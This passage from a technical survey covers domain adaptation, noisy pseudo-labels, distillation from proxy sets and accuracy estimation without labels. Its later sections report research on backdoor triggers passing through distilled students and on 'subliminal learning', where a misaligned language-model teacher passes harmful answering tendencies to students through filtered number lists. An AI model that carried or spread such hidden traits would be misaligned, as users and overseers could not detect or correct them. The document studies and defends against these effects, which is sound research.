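Relabelling each example by its nearest probability-weighted centroid can recover a class that the model never predicts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cars and trucks, and the model gives every car a 5% probability of being a truck and every truck a 35% probability. Its top label is always "car", but trucks supply 87.5% of the weight in the truck centroid and only 41% in the car centroid. If cars and trucks form separate clusters, each truck is therefore nearer to the truck centroid and gets the right label.

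The method therefore assumes that the classes form clusters and that the model's lower-ranked probabilities still help identify the correct class. It fails for trucks whose features lie among those of cars. On VisDA, the benchmark of rendered images and photographs, SHOT raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 82.9%. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.3% to 94.9%, but on trucks it reached only 58.2%, and on cars it fell by ten points. The gains are not due to relabelling alone, since SHOT also trains the network to make individually confident predictions that are spread across all the classes.

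Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023), in *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use neighbours instead of centroids. Like *ProxyMix*, their method averages the predictions for an image's nearest neighbours, but it takes the top class as the new label. Each label then gets a weight in training,

w = exp(−H(p̂) / log C)

where p̂ is the averaged prediction, H its entropy and C the number of classes. The weight is 1 if all the neighbours are certain of the same class, and 0.37 if their average is spread evenly over every class. Even the least trustworthy label therefore keeps more than a third of its influence. The method reached 90.0% on VisDA, 1.8 points above the previous best.

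Weighting labels by neighbour agreement assumes that neighbours who agree are probably right, which is doubtful where the model is consistently wrong. Yi and colleagues checked this assumption on VisDA using the source model's own features. They called a photograph's neighbour misleading if the neighbour's predicted label differed from the photograph's true label. In every class, a large share of the neighbours were misleading, some with a confidence above 0.75. If all of a photograph's neighbours are misleading in this way, the wrong label gets full weight.

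The check somewhat overstates the problem with neighbour voting. It counts a truck image near a car image in feature space as misleading even if the truck is labelled correctly, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that misleading neighbours do not strictly meet their definition of unbounded noise. They also measured the neighbours at the start of adaptation, but Litrico and colleagues keep reorganising the features during training so that similar images move together. This may be why their method does well despite the problem.

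### What a student learns before it memorises

A student trained on partly wrong labels often predicts the right class for mislabelled examples at first, and learns the wrong labels only later. Early in training it picks up patterns that many examples share, so the correctly labelled examples of a class influence its predictions for the mislabelled ones. With more training it can also fit the wrong labels. Researchers had studied this *early-training effect* with bounded random label noise, and Yi and colleagues prove a version of it for unbounded noise.

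In their proof, the student is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. The two classes have means μ and −μ, where μ has length 1, and standard deviation σ. Every point whose projection onto its own class mean is at most r gets the wrong label, so the side of each class that faces the other is entirely mislabelled. If r is below 1, fewer than half the labels are wrong. With enough data and a small enough σ, there is then a moment in training when the student's accuracy on the mislabelled points is at least

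1 − exp(−g(σ)² / 200)

The function g increases without limit as σ shrinks, so the guarantee is strongest for tight classes. It weakens quickly as σ grows: if 16% of the labels are wrong, the formula guarantees 99.7% accuracy at σ = 0.01, 75% at σ = 0.02 and only 4.5% at σ = 0.1, where the class means are still 20 standard deviations apart. A real student may do far better than the guarantee, but the theorem gives little assurance about classes that overlap.

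The theorem also assumes that labels are flipped equally in both classes, so the errors largely cancel in the early updates. A shifted cut-off, however, mislabels mainly one class. In the faulty instrument example, the wrong labels follow a simple rule, "positive above 0", which a student could learn as early as the correct rule.

The effect appears on real images. Yi and colleagues started students as copies of the source model and trained them on its labels. In the first few batches, the students became more accurate than the labels. They then began to memorise the labels' errors, much sooner than students usually memorise human annotation mistakes. A method that corrects the labels once per epoch therefore mostly acted too late.

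*Early-learning regularisation* (ELR), which dates from 2020, works on every batch. It keeps a running average ȳ of the student's past predictions for each image and adds a term to the loss:

L_ELR = log(1 − ȳ · f(x))

Here f(x) is the current prediction, and the dot product multiplies the two probabilities for each class and sums the results. Suppose the average for an image is 80% truck and 20% car. If the student still predicts 70% truck, the term is log 0.38 = −0.97. If it now predicts 30% truck, the term rises to log 0.62 = −0.48. Minimising the loss therefore keeps the student's predictions close to its earlier ones. The average must not change too slowly, because the useful phase is short.

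| Method | VisDA | VisDA with ELR | DomainNet | DomainNet with ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 46.6% | 74.6% | 61.0% | 73.8% |
| SHOT | 82.9% | 84.1% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| G-SFDA | 84.8% | 86.4% | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| NRC | 85.4% | 85.8% | 76.4% | 79.4% |

The first row overstates the benefit, because it compares an unadapted model with one that has trained on the target images. The other rows, where ELR is the only addition, show gains of 0.4 to 3 points. (G-SFDA and NRC are both neighbour-based methods.)

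ELR's effect varied by class. Used alone, it raised accuracy on knives from 6.3% to 97.1%. In all four VisDA comparisons, ELR lowered accuracy on trucks and raised accuracy on cars. With SHOT, for example, accuracy on trucks fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The source model had mislabelled more than 90% of knives and more than 90% of trucks, so the share of wrong labels cannot explain why ELR helped one class and hurt the other. A likely explanation is that the students classified many trucks as cars in the first few batches and ELR then preserved that mistake.

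### Correcting class confusions

If a model often mistakes trucks for cars, a user can build that habit into the training. Diamant and colleagues do this with a *transition matrix* T, whose entry tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of class j gets the label i. Then

p(label | x) = T p(class | x)

The student predicts the true class, the matrix converts that prediction into the label the image would probably get, and training compares the result with the actual label. Suppose 40% of trucks get the label "car". If the student gives "truck" a probability of 1 and the label is "car", ordinary cross-entropy is infinite. With the matrix, the loss is only −log 0.4 = 0.92, so it pushes the student much less towards predicting "car". After training, the user discards the matrix.

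The matrix must be learned together with the student, and many combinations of the two fit the labels equally well. Diamant and colleagues therefore favour matrices with small diagonal entries, which attribute more of the labels to error, and pull the matrix towards a rough estimate based on how similar each class's images are to the other centroids. This recovers the true matrix only if correct labels outweigh the errors in each class. The source model's raw labels on VisDA would not meet this condition for knives and trucks. Diamant and colleagues get better labels by computing the centroids with features from Swin-B, a strong network pretrained on ImageNet.

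Methods that correct for label errors using a matrix of error rates for each class assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class. After a shift in the data, the model's errors also depend on where the input lies. Suppose a faulty instrument puts half of the negative cases above the model's old cut-off, so the model labels them positive. Even with the true matrix, a flexible student would still predict positive just above the cut-off, because every label there is positive and that prediction explains them best.

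Correcting confusions nevertheless helped on DomainNet, presumably because some of the noise there is bounded:

| Labels and correction | DomainNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| SHOT | 67.3% |
| Swin-B labels, no correction | 65.3% |
| Swin-B labels, learned matrix | 69.6% |
| Swin-B labels, true matrix | 72.5% |
| Labels from a better-trained Swin-B, no correction | 71.5% |

The learned matrix added 4.3 points, and a perfect one would have added 7.2. Swin-B with more pretraining added 6.2 points without any correction, so better labels helped more than learning how the labels go wrong. The learned matrix also contained mistakes, such as a high mislabelling rate for knives on VisDA, although more than 90% of them had the right label.

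### A vision-language model as second labeller

Methods that use clusters, early predictions or confusion matrices all rework what the source model produces. A second model can supply information that the source model lacks. Recent methods use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a picture of a truck" and choosing the closest match.

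Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Confusion Loop*, use CLIP to target the source model's typical mistakes. They first average the source model's predictions for each class to find which classes it confuses and in which direction, since it may mistake trucks for buses more often than buses for trucks. For each such pair they give CLIP an extra text, such as "a truck that looks like a bus", which counts towards "truck". If CLIP and the source model agree on an image, the training label is the prediction with the lower entropy. If they disagree, the label is a mixture of the two predictions that favours the more certain model. After training, the user keeps only the adapted source model.

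In *A Tale of Two Experts*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the two models as equals. They use the images that both models label the same way as "pseudo-source" data to initialise a small adapter in the source model and a trainable text prompt in CLIP. They then train the two models towards agreement on the remaining images. The method assumes that two models trained on different data seldom make the same mistake.

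Both methods do much better than SHOT, which scores 82.7% on VisDA and 71.9% on Office-Home in their comparisons. Yu and colleagues reach 91.2% and 84.8%, and Wang and colleagues 92.2% and 86.3%. Office-Home shows fairly clearly how much of this CLIP could have done alone, because it has four styles of image and the researchers adapt a model from each style to every other. Each range below covers three source models. The figures for unadapted models come from Yu and colleagues, and the rest from Wang and colleagues.

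| Target images | Source model | SHOT | CLIP alone | Source model adapted with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 49.9–64.2% | 67.9–74.2% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| Clip art | 40.9–46.3% | 54.5–58.6% | 62.9% | 73.0–74.1% |
| Product photos | 60.1–78.1% | 77.9–84.5% | 90.1% | 92.8–93.6% |
| Everyday photos | 62.5–73.9% | 79.4–82.3% | 88.5% | 92.2–92.6% |

CLIP alone beats SHOT on every style. On average, it accounts for about four fifths of the improvement from the unadapted source model to the final one. The choice of source model also hardly matters after adaptation. For art, the three source models differ by 14 points before adaptation, and all three end at 86.0%. With SHOT, which has no second model, they still differ by six points.

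The combination still adds three to four points to CLIP's own accuracy on three of the styles, and more than ten on clip art. Some of that gain may come from the source model and some from training on the target images. A run starting from a network with no source training would separate the two. The extra texts about confused classes contribute relatively little, since replacing them with ordinary CLIP predictions lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on VisDA and about 1.5 on Office-Home.

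Yu and colleagues' ablations also suggest that most of the gain was transferred from CLIP. Training the two models only to agree, without the method's other losses, raised accuracy from 59.2% to 78.5% on Office-Home and from 49.2% to 83.9% on VisDA. That is more than three quarters of the total improvement on each dataset.

Someone who only needs accuracy on the target data should try CLIP alone first. But adding CLIP as a second labeller, like using images generated by Stable Diffusion, does not preserve the source model's labelling. It replaces the source model's labels where they differ from CLIP's, and some of those labels may reflect information that was missing from CLIP's training data. For example, CLIP, which was trained on web captions, should not override the labels of an X-ray classifier trained on confirmed diagnoses.

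### A source model built to mislead

An owner can also deliberately train a model to give useless labels outside its intended domain, so that nobody can adapt or copy it without permission. This is called *non-transferable learning*. One term in the loss trains the model to classify its own domain correctly, while a second pushes its outputs and features for another chosen domain as far as possible from those for its own. The model then usually assigns all images from the excluded domain to one class.

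*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what a student learns from such a teacher. The teacher's own domain was CIFAR-10, and the excluded domain was STL, another photo dataset with the same ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Images that the teacher labelled | Student on CIFAR-10 | Student on STL |
|---|---|---|
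| (The teacher itself) | 90.8% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| STL | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Both | 76.6% | 10.5% |

With an ordinary teacher, even shader patterns could train a CIFAR-10 student. With this teacher, the student learned nothing from photographs of the right kinds of object, because the teacher's labels for them were unrelated to its real task. The student trained only on CIFAR-10 images did far better on STL than its teacher, because its training data included none of the misleading labels. But a user without the source data may not know which images the teacher will mislabel.

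Synthesising images from the network does not avoid its wrong labels on the excluded domain. Many methods generate images on which the student and the teacher disagree, and a student that has learned only the real task disagrees with the teacher most on images from the excluded domain. Matching the stored batch-normalisation averages also pulls the generated images towards that domain, because the owner trained the network on both domains.

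Hong and colleagues' defence, ATEsc, selects synthetic images for training the student by testing how easily the teacher's labels change. Images from the teacher's own domain tend to lie close to the borders between classes, so a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels flips the label. The excluded images lie deep inside a single class, and the same kind of change doesn't flip their labels. The defence applies this test to every synthetic image and trains the student only on those whose labels flip. An optional second step uses the stable images as negative examples, pushing the student's outputs on them away from the teacher's.

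The table shows the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three methods of synthesising images, for the same teacher as above.

| Synthesis method | No defence | Filter only | Filter and negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFQ | 52.5% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| CMI | 37.7% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| NAYER | 48.7% | 64.4% | 52.7% |

Filtering recovers 12 to 16 points but leaves the students at least 22 points below the teacher. It also goes against the usual advice to keep the images with the most secure labels, because doing so here would probably favour the misleading ones. Like Frank and Davis's attack, the test needs the teacher's gradients. An owner could presumably defeat the test by training the teacher to resist small changes to images from its own domain too.

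The negative examples reduced accuracy somewhat in these runs, but they matter when the excluded domain is a *backdoor*, meaning ordinary images with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the model output a class the attacker chose. With CMI, the trigger worked on 100% of test images for an undefended student and on 96.5% after filtering. Adding the negative examples reduced this to 3.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With NAYER, the trigger still worked on 34.6% of images on average, and the rate varied enormously between runs.

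## What the labels transmit besides the task

Training on a proxy set can change a student in ways the user did not want, even when the labels are accurate and the source model is honest. The labels depend on the whole source model, including tendencies unrelated to the task, and a student can learn some of these tendencies from examples that seem unrelated to them.

### Bias in the probabilities of wrong classes

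Soft labels are the most obvious way to transmit more than the task. They include probabilities for the wrong classes, which let a student learn about huskies from a photograph of a wolf but can also pass on the model's misleading associations.

Suppose a hospital used a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and the machine printed a marker on every film. A classifier trained on these films gives one healthy film a 5% probability of tuberculosis, and the same film with the marker 30%. The hard label is "normal" in both cases, which is correct, but the marker has multiplied the odds of tuberculosis by about eight. A student that learns this from the soft labels will apply it to other films, so adding the marker to a film with a 20% probability would raise it to 67%. Hard labels would reveal this bias only on films close enough to the decision threshold for the marker to change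 the diagnosis.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned a small teacher on synthetic documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. They then trained a student by on-policy distillation, using the teacher's soft labels for the student's own continuations of ordinary text. They screened out text that mentioned bears or related words, but the student still came to favour bears, compared with a control student whose teacher had trained on documents without animals.

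The text did not mention bears, but in its labels the teacher put bear-related words among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the experiment used only those top ten tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it, possibly because other related words remained. A user who screens only the inputs of a proxy set can therefore miss a bias that is visible in its soft labels.

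### Subliminal learning

Some transfer is to be expected when a student sees the teacher's full distribution, as Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. It is more surprising that traits can also pass through hard labels that have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. The usual experiment works as follows:

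1. Give a chat model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats". This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, did this with 100,000 lists from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they asked the students what animal they loved, 42% of the answers named a cat, compared with 8% for the original model. Training on numbers does not have this effect by itself, since control students in Tang and colleagues' experiments did not acquire the preference from an unbiased model's numbers.

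The numbers could in principle encode references to cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, therefore used another language model to find and remove suspicious lists, such as those containing 9 (for nine lives) or 99 97 116 (ASCII for "cat"). Students trained on the remaining lists still acquired the trait.

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher trained to behave harmfully. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. The researchers acknowledged that most of the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

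Traits can also pass through more ordinary training data than number lists. Blank and colleagues found this with computer code and paraphrased instructions. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales passed through summaries almost 100% of the time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to the proxy sets in earlier sections. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match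 only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise.

The student never saw a digit or a digit label, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Students in earlier sections also learned from unrelated images, but their labels concerned the right classes.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the teacher's loss on its own task. The teacher takes one small training step:

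Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's inputs change with each weight. After its step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where ε and η are small positive numbers. The student's loss on the teacher's task then changes by about

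∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/ε) ‖J Δ_T‖²

This is never positive, so imitating the teacher cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task, and usually makes it better.

Suppose the teacher's step changes two weights by +1 and −2, and the labels depend only on the sum of the two. The sum has fallen by 1, so training on the labels lowers both of the student's weights equally, say by 0.1 each. The first weight moves in the wrong direction, but the loss on the teacher's task still falls because it is twice as sensitive to the second weight, which moves in the right one. The inputs could be digits, noise or anything else, as long as the teacher's training changed its outputs on them.

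The theorem assumes that both models start from the same or nearly the same weights, and that the student takes a single small step towards the teacher's actual outputs. Real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still favoured the digit task on 78% of steps, though only slightly. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for matching the teacher and for the digit task was 0.0075. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's meaningless outputs as well as before.

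A shared start is sufficient under these assumptions but may not be necessary. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely matched start was not needed in the digit experiment, and that transfer depended on whether the two models had compatible output layers.

The theorem also does not directly cover the cat experiment, because the student there is trained on sampled numbers instead of probabilities, and the teacher has not taken a training step. The teacher differs from the student only in its system prompt.

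### What the student learns from the numbers

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, which is added to a model's activations to push its answers towards some trait. They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations between the cat prompt and a neutral prompt, and the student's as the average change caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 when the student was trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

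They then tested whether the vector was the cause. Replacing the cat prompt with the vector still produced numbers that passed on the preference. Keeping the prompt but removing the vector produced numbers that passed on almost none of it. In the trained student, reversing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

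This account may also explain why some traits do not transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the preferences that the vector could produce directly. For four of the animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector never made the model name the animal, and the students did not learn the preference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more dismissive in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. They found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. A Qwen model's baseline preference for wolves was 8.9%, and students reached 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

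The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and without that prompt its preference for wolves was only 12.9%. For cats and eagles, activating the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

These two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Nief and colleagues also found that a single direction in the LoRA addition accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64, and Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. The steering-vector account mainly describes what the student learns, while the LoRA experiments show how much the training settings and the prompt affect whether the student learns it and whether the effect is visible.

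However, both studies now seem to have drawn the limits of the effect too narrowly. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M while training all its weights. They also used plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Even in the larger Qwen model, tuning the learning rate for each rank and supplying many more distinct examples produces transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning. So calling the effect an "artefact" seems too strong, and one failed attempt to reproduce it is not good evidence that a set is safe.

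### A trait can arrive as a different trait

Most of these experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how each teacher changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers. The experiments varied the model, the type of trait and the kind of training data, but the teacher and student always started from the same model.

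In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer, often a similar one, gained more relative to the original model than the teacher's trait did. For example, a teacher prompted to favour emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". With a vermilion teacher, the student's average log-probability ended higher than a control student's by 10.89 for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". All the reddish colours had gained about equally early in training, but red and scarlet then gained more than the others.

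A large gain does not necessarily make an answer the most common. When Zhao and Zhong ranked answers by final probability instead of gain, others still often outranked the teacher's trait.

Amjith and colleagues found that even the direction of a preference can be lost. Students of teachers prompted to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students almost never named a cat, and the third named one 60% of the time. The result was different for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite 3% of the time when the teacher hated it and 65% of the time when the teacher loved it.

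The change also extended to images. Amjith and colleagues used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When a cat student interpreted "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points, although the student had trained only on numbers. Colours and art styles barely changed.

This fits the steering-vector account fairly well. A vector for vermilion probably overlaps with one for red, and a prompt about hating cats still brings up cats. In Zhao and Zhong's comparisons, the effect of adding the teacher's vector to the original model was also one of the best predictors of which traits would gain, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. A user who tests a student only for the source model's known biases may therefore miss traits the student has acquired.

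### When the base models differ

Blank and colleagues' account predicts little transfer between different models, because the same trait affects each model's numbers differently. Adding a trait vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same trait.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless found some transfer between different models. They trained students under many combinations of settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median increase in that probability among those runs.

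| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

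All of these results are statistically significant, so a shared initialization is not strictly necessary. But the effect between different models was usually tiny, and the strongest effects in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. These models are also much smaller than most that people would want to copy.

Soft labels transmitted preferences between models more easily, and the preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with compatible vocabularies. Much of this transfer was probably due to ordinary bias in the probabilities, though. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model remained. Ordinary text may also be riskier than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through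 filtered natural language.

### What this means for a proxy set

The risk is greatest when the student starts from the same base model as the source model but does not yet have its traits. Barbero and colleagues, for example, trained the untuned OLMo 2 on examples extracted from its chat version. If the chat version had acquired an unwanted trait during tuning, the examples might have passed it on along with the ability to follow instructions.

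In most rehearsal, the student starts as a copy of the source model, so it already has the source model's traits. The labels would then tend to preserve those traits, which is usually what the user wants. But if the new training is supposed to remove a trait, the rehearsal examples may counteract that training.

The evidence of a serious risk is weak for a student that has a different base model and receives only hard labels. It is probably also weak for an image classifier that starts from its own random weights. But whatever its starting weights, a student can still learn ordinary bias from soft labels, such as the association between the X-ray marker and tuberculosis.

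Reading the examples may not reveal a subliminal trait, because no single example has to be unusual. Suppose a trait doubles how often the teacher writes a particular number, from 1% to 2%. A list of ten numbers would then include it 18% of the time instead of 10%, so seeing it in one list is only weak evidence of the trait. Over 100,000 numbers, it would appear about 2,000 times instead of 1,000, which is easy to detect if the user knows the normal count.

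How often the teacher produces each number can carry much of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

In larger chat models, the signal seems to depend on the context of particular tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to *divergence tokens*, where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. These made up about 5% to 18% of the data. Excluding them from training mostly removed the transfer, but finding them requires knowing what a teacher with another trait would have predicted.

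A researcher who planted the trait can make that comparison by running the same model without the cat prompt. Someone who inherits a frozen model usually has no version without the unwanted trait, and may not know which trait to look for.

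## Checking a proxy set before training on it

In the faulty instrument example, the source model labels every reading above 0 positive. Suppose a user receives a batch of unlabelled readings from a new site, half centred on 0 and half on 2, and wants to know how many of the model's labels are right. Two different situations could have produced this batch.

In the first world, the instrument reads one unit too high, half the patients have the disease, and 73.9% of the labels are right. In the second, the instrument is accurate and a given reading implies the same probability of disease as it did at the source site, but about 72% of the patients have the disease, and 85.9% of the labels are right. The readings and the model's probabilities have the same distributions in both worlds.

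A check that uses only the readings and the model's outputs must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. An answer of 85.9% would be 12 points too high in the first world, and an answer halfway between the two correct ones would be six points off in both. More readings would not help, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that knowing the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. That also requires an assumption that fixes how the target inputs are labelled. One such assumption is *covariate shift*, where each input keeps its old label probabilities, as in the second world. Another is *label shift*, where the class frequencies change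 but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Every check without labels depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is *average confidence*, the mean of the model's top probabilities. For the batch of readings it is 85.9%, which equals the model's accuracy in the second world because the model is still calibrated there.

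Neural networks are usually overconfident, so users first adjust the temperature until average confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data. In Garg and colleagues' tests on new versions of the ImageNet test photographs, this adjustment reduced the average error of the estimate from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points.

Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) instead. It uses labelled source data to find a threshold t such that

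share of source examples with confidence below t = error rate on source examples

The estimated error rate at the new site is then the share of target examples with confidence below t. In the instrument example, the source model is wrong on 15.9% of source cases, and t is 0.66 because 15.9% of source cases have confidence below that value. At the new site, 14.7% of cases have confidence below 0.66, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 85.3%. If the instrument is faulty, this estimate is 11 points too high and wrongly suggests that the new site is slightly easier than the old one.

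Other estimates use *agreement* between models. If two models trained on the same data from different random starts disagree on 10% of inputs, the estimated error rate is 10%. This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Two models that both learned the cut-off at 0 would agree on every reading, so their estimated accuracy would be 100%.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on source inputs and on target inputs, then plotted one rate against the other. After a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, the points often fell on a line, and nearly the same line related the networks' source accuracy to their target accuracy. A user can therefore fit the line without target labels and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

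Where the pattern held, the estimates were within about two percentage points on average. The pattern did not hold for images of cancer tissue or for wildlife photographs from camera traps. The user can at least see this failure, because the agreement points do not form a line either.

Someone who has only the frozen model cannot use most of these methods. Calibration and ATC need labelled source data, and the agreement methods need other models trained on those data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimators also commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, which is false if the instrument is faulty.

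However, the owner could fit a temperature or an ATC threshold before the data disappear and publish it with the model, since each is a single number. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends this to separate settings for each class. Its tool, MOVAL, fits the settings once on labelled source data and does not need those data again.

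Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, need no source examples at all. They adapt a copy of the model to the target data, then count how often the original and the copy disagree. The estimate rests on the inequality

error of the original ≤ disagreement with the copy + error of the copy

so it is good if the copy is nearly always right. If adaptation moved the instrument model's cut-off from 0 to 1, the two models would disagree on 24% of readings. The true error rate is 26% in the first world but only 14% in the second, where the cut-off should not have moved.

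The original and the copy may also make the same mistakes, and comparing their labels misses these errors because the labels agree. To compensate, Lee and colleagues slightly alter each image in the direction that most changes the copy's output before comparing the labels. This makes images near a border between classes more likely to count as errors.

### How the estimates have done in tests

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating a model's error rate on ten image datasets with 18 groups of shifts. Its method, FRAP, mixes the model's probabilities with those of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. FRAP then scores how closely the model's output matches the mixture and applies a threshold, as ATC does. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates.

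| Estimate | What it needs from the source | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two models | A second model trained on the same data | 14.9 |
| Average confidence | Nothing, or labelled data to calibrate it | 12.3 |
| CLIP's labels, treated as the truth | Nothing | 10.3 |
| ATC | Labelled data to set the threshold | 8.5 |
| FRAP | Labelled data to set the threshold | 6.5 |

Even the best method would often fail to distinguish a set with 92% correct labels from one with 86%. The ranking of the methods also changes with the data. On handwritten digits, average confidence was within 2.0 points, while FRAP was off by 12.4 points.

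When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, FRAP's average gap was still only 8.1 points, slightly smaller than ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold, which a user without source data cannot set.

Lee and colleagues report an average gap of 3.3 points without source examples across 63 pairs of source and target data, compared with 14.0 points for agreement between two models. This is encouraging, but 38 of the 63 pairs used artificially corrupted versions of small photographs. They also chose parts of the method by experimenting on such benchmarks, so the gap may be larger for a new kind of data.

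Estimates are much worse for individual classes. In classification tests by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, the best version of MOVAL estimated overall accuracy with an average error of 3.1 points. The error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of a class's true cases that the model finds) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of the model's labels for a class that are right).

Subtypes of a class that are absent from the source data also cause errors. When target images showed such subtypes in Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC was off by an average of about 7 to 20 points, depending on the dataset. For severe shifts, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from the new site.

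### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the user draws 200 items at random from a proxy set of 10,000. An expert labels them without seeing the model's labels, and the expert's labels match the model's on 184. The estimated label accuracy is 184/200 = 92%.

A different sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the accuracy p̂ observed in n items:

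[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here the interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. Estimating it requires a random sample and a reliable expert, but no assumption about the shift. The size of the full set hardly matters, so 200 items would give about the same precision for a set of a million.

The intervals for individual classes are much wider, because each class has only a fraction of the 200 items:

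| What the user checks | Items audited | Labels right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 200 | 184 (92%) | 87–95% |
| One of ten equally common classes | 20 | 18 (90%) | 70–97% |
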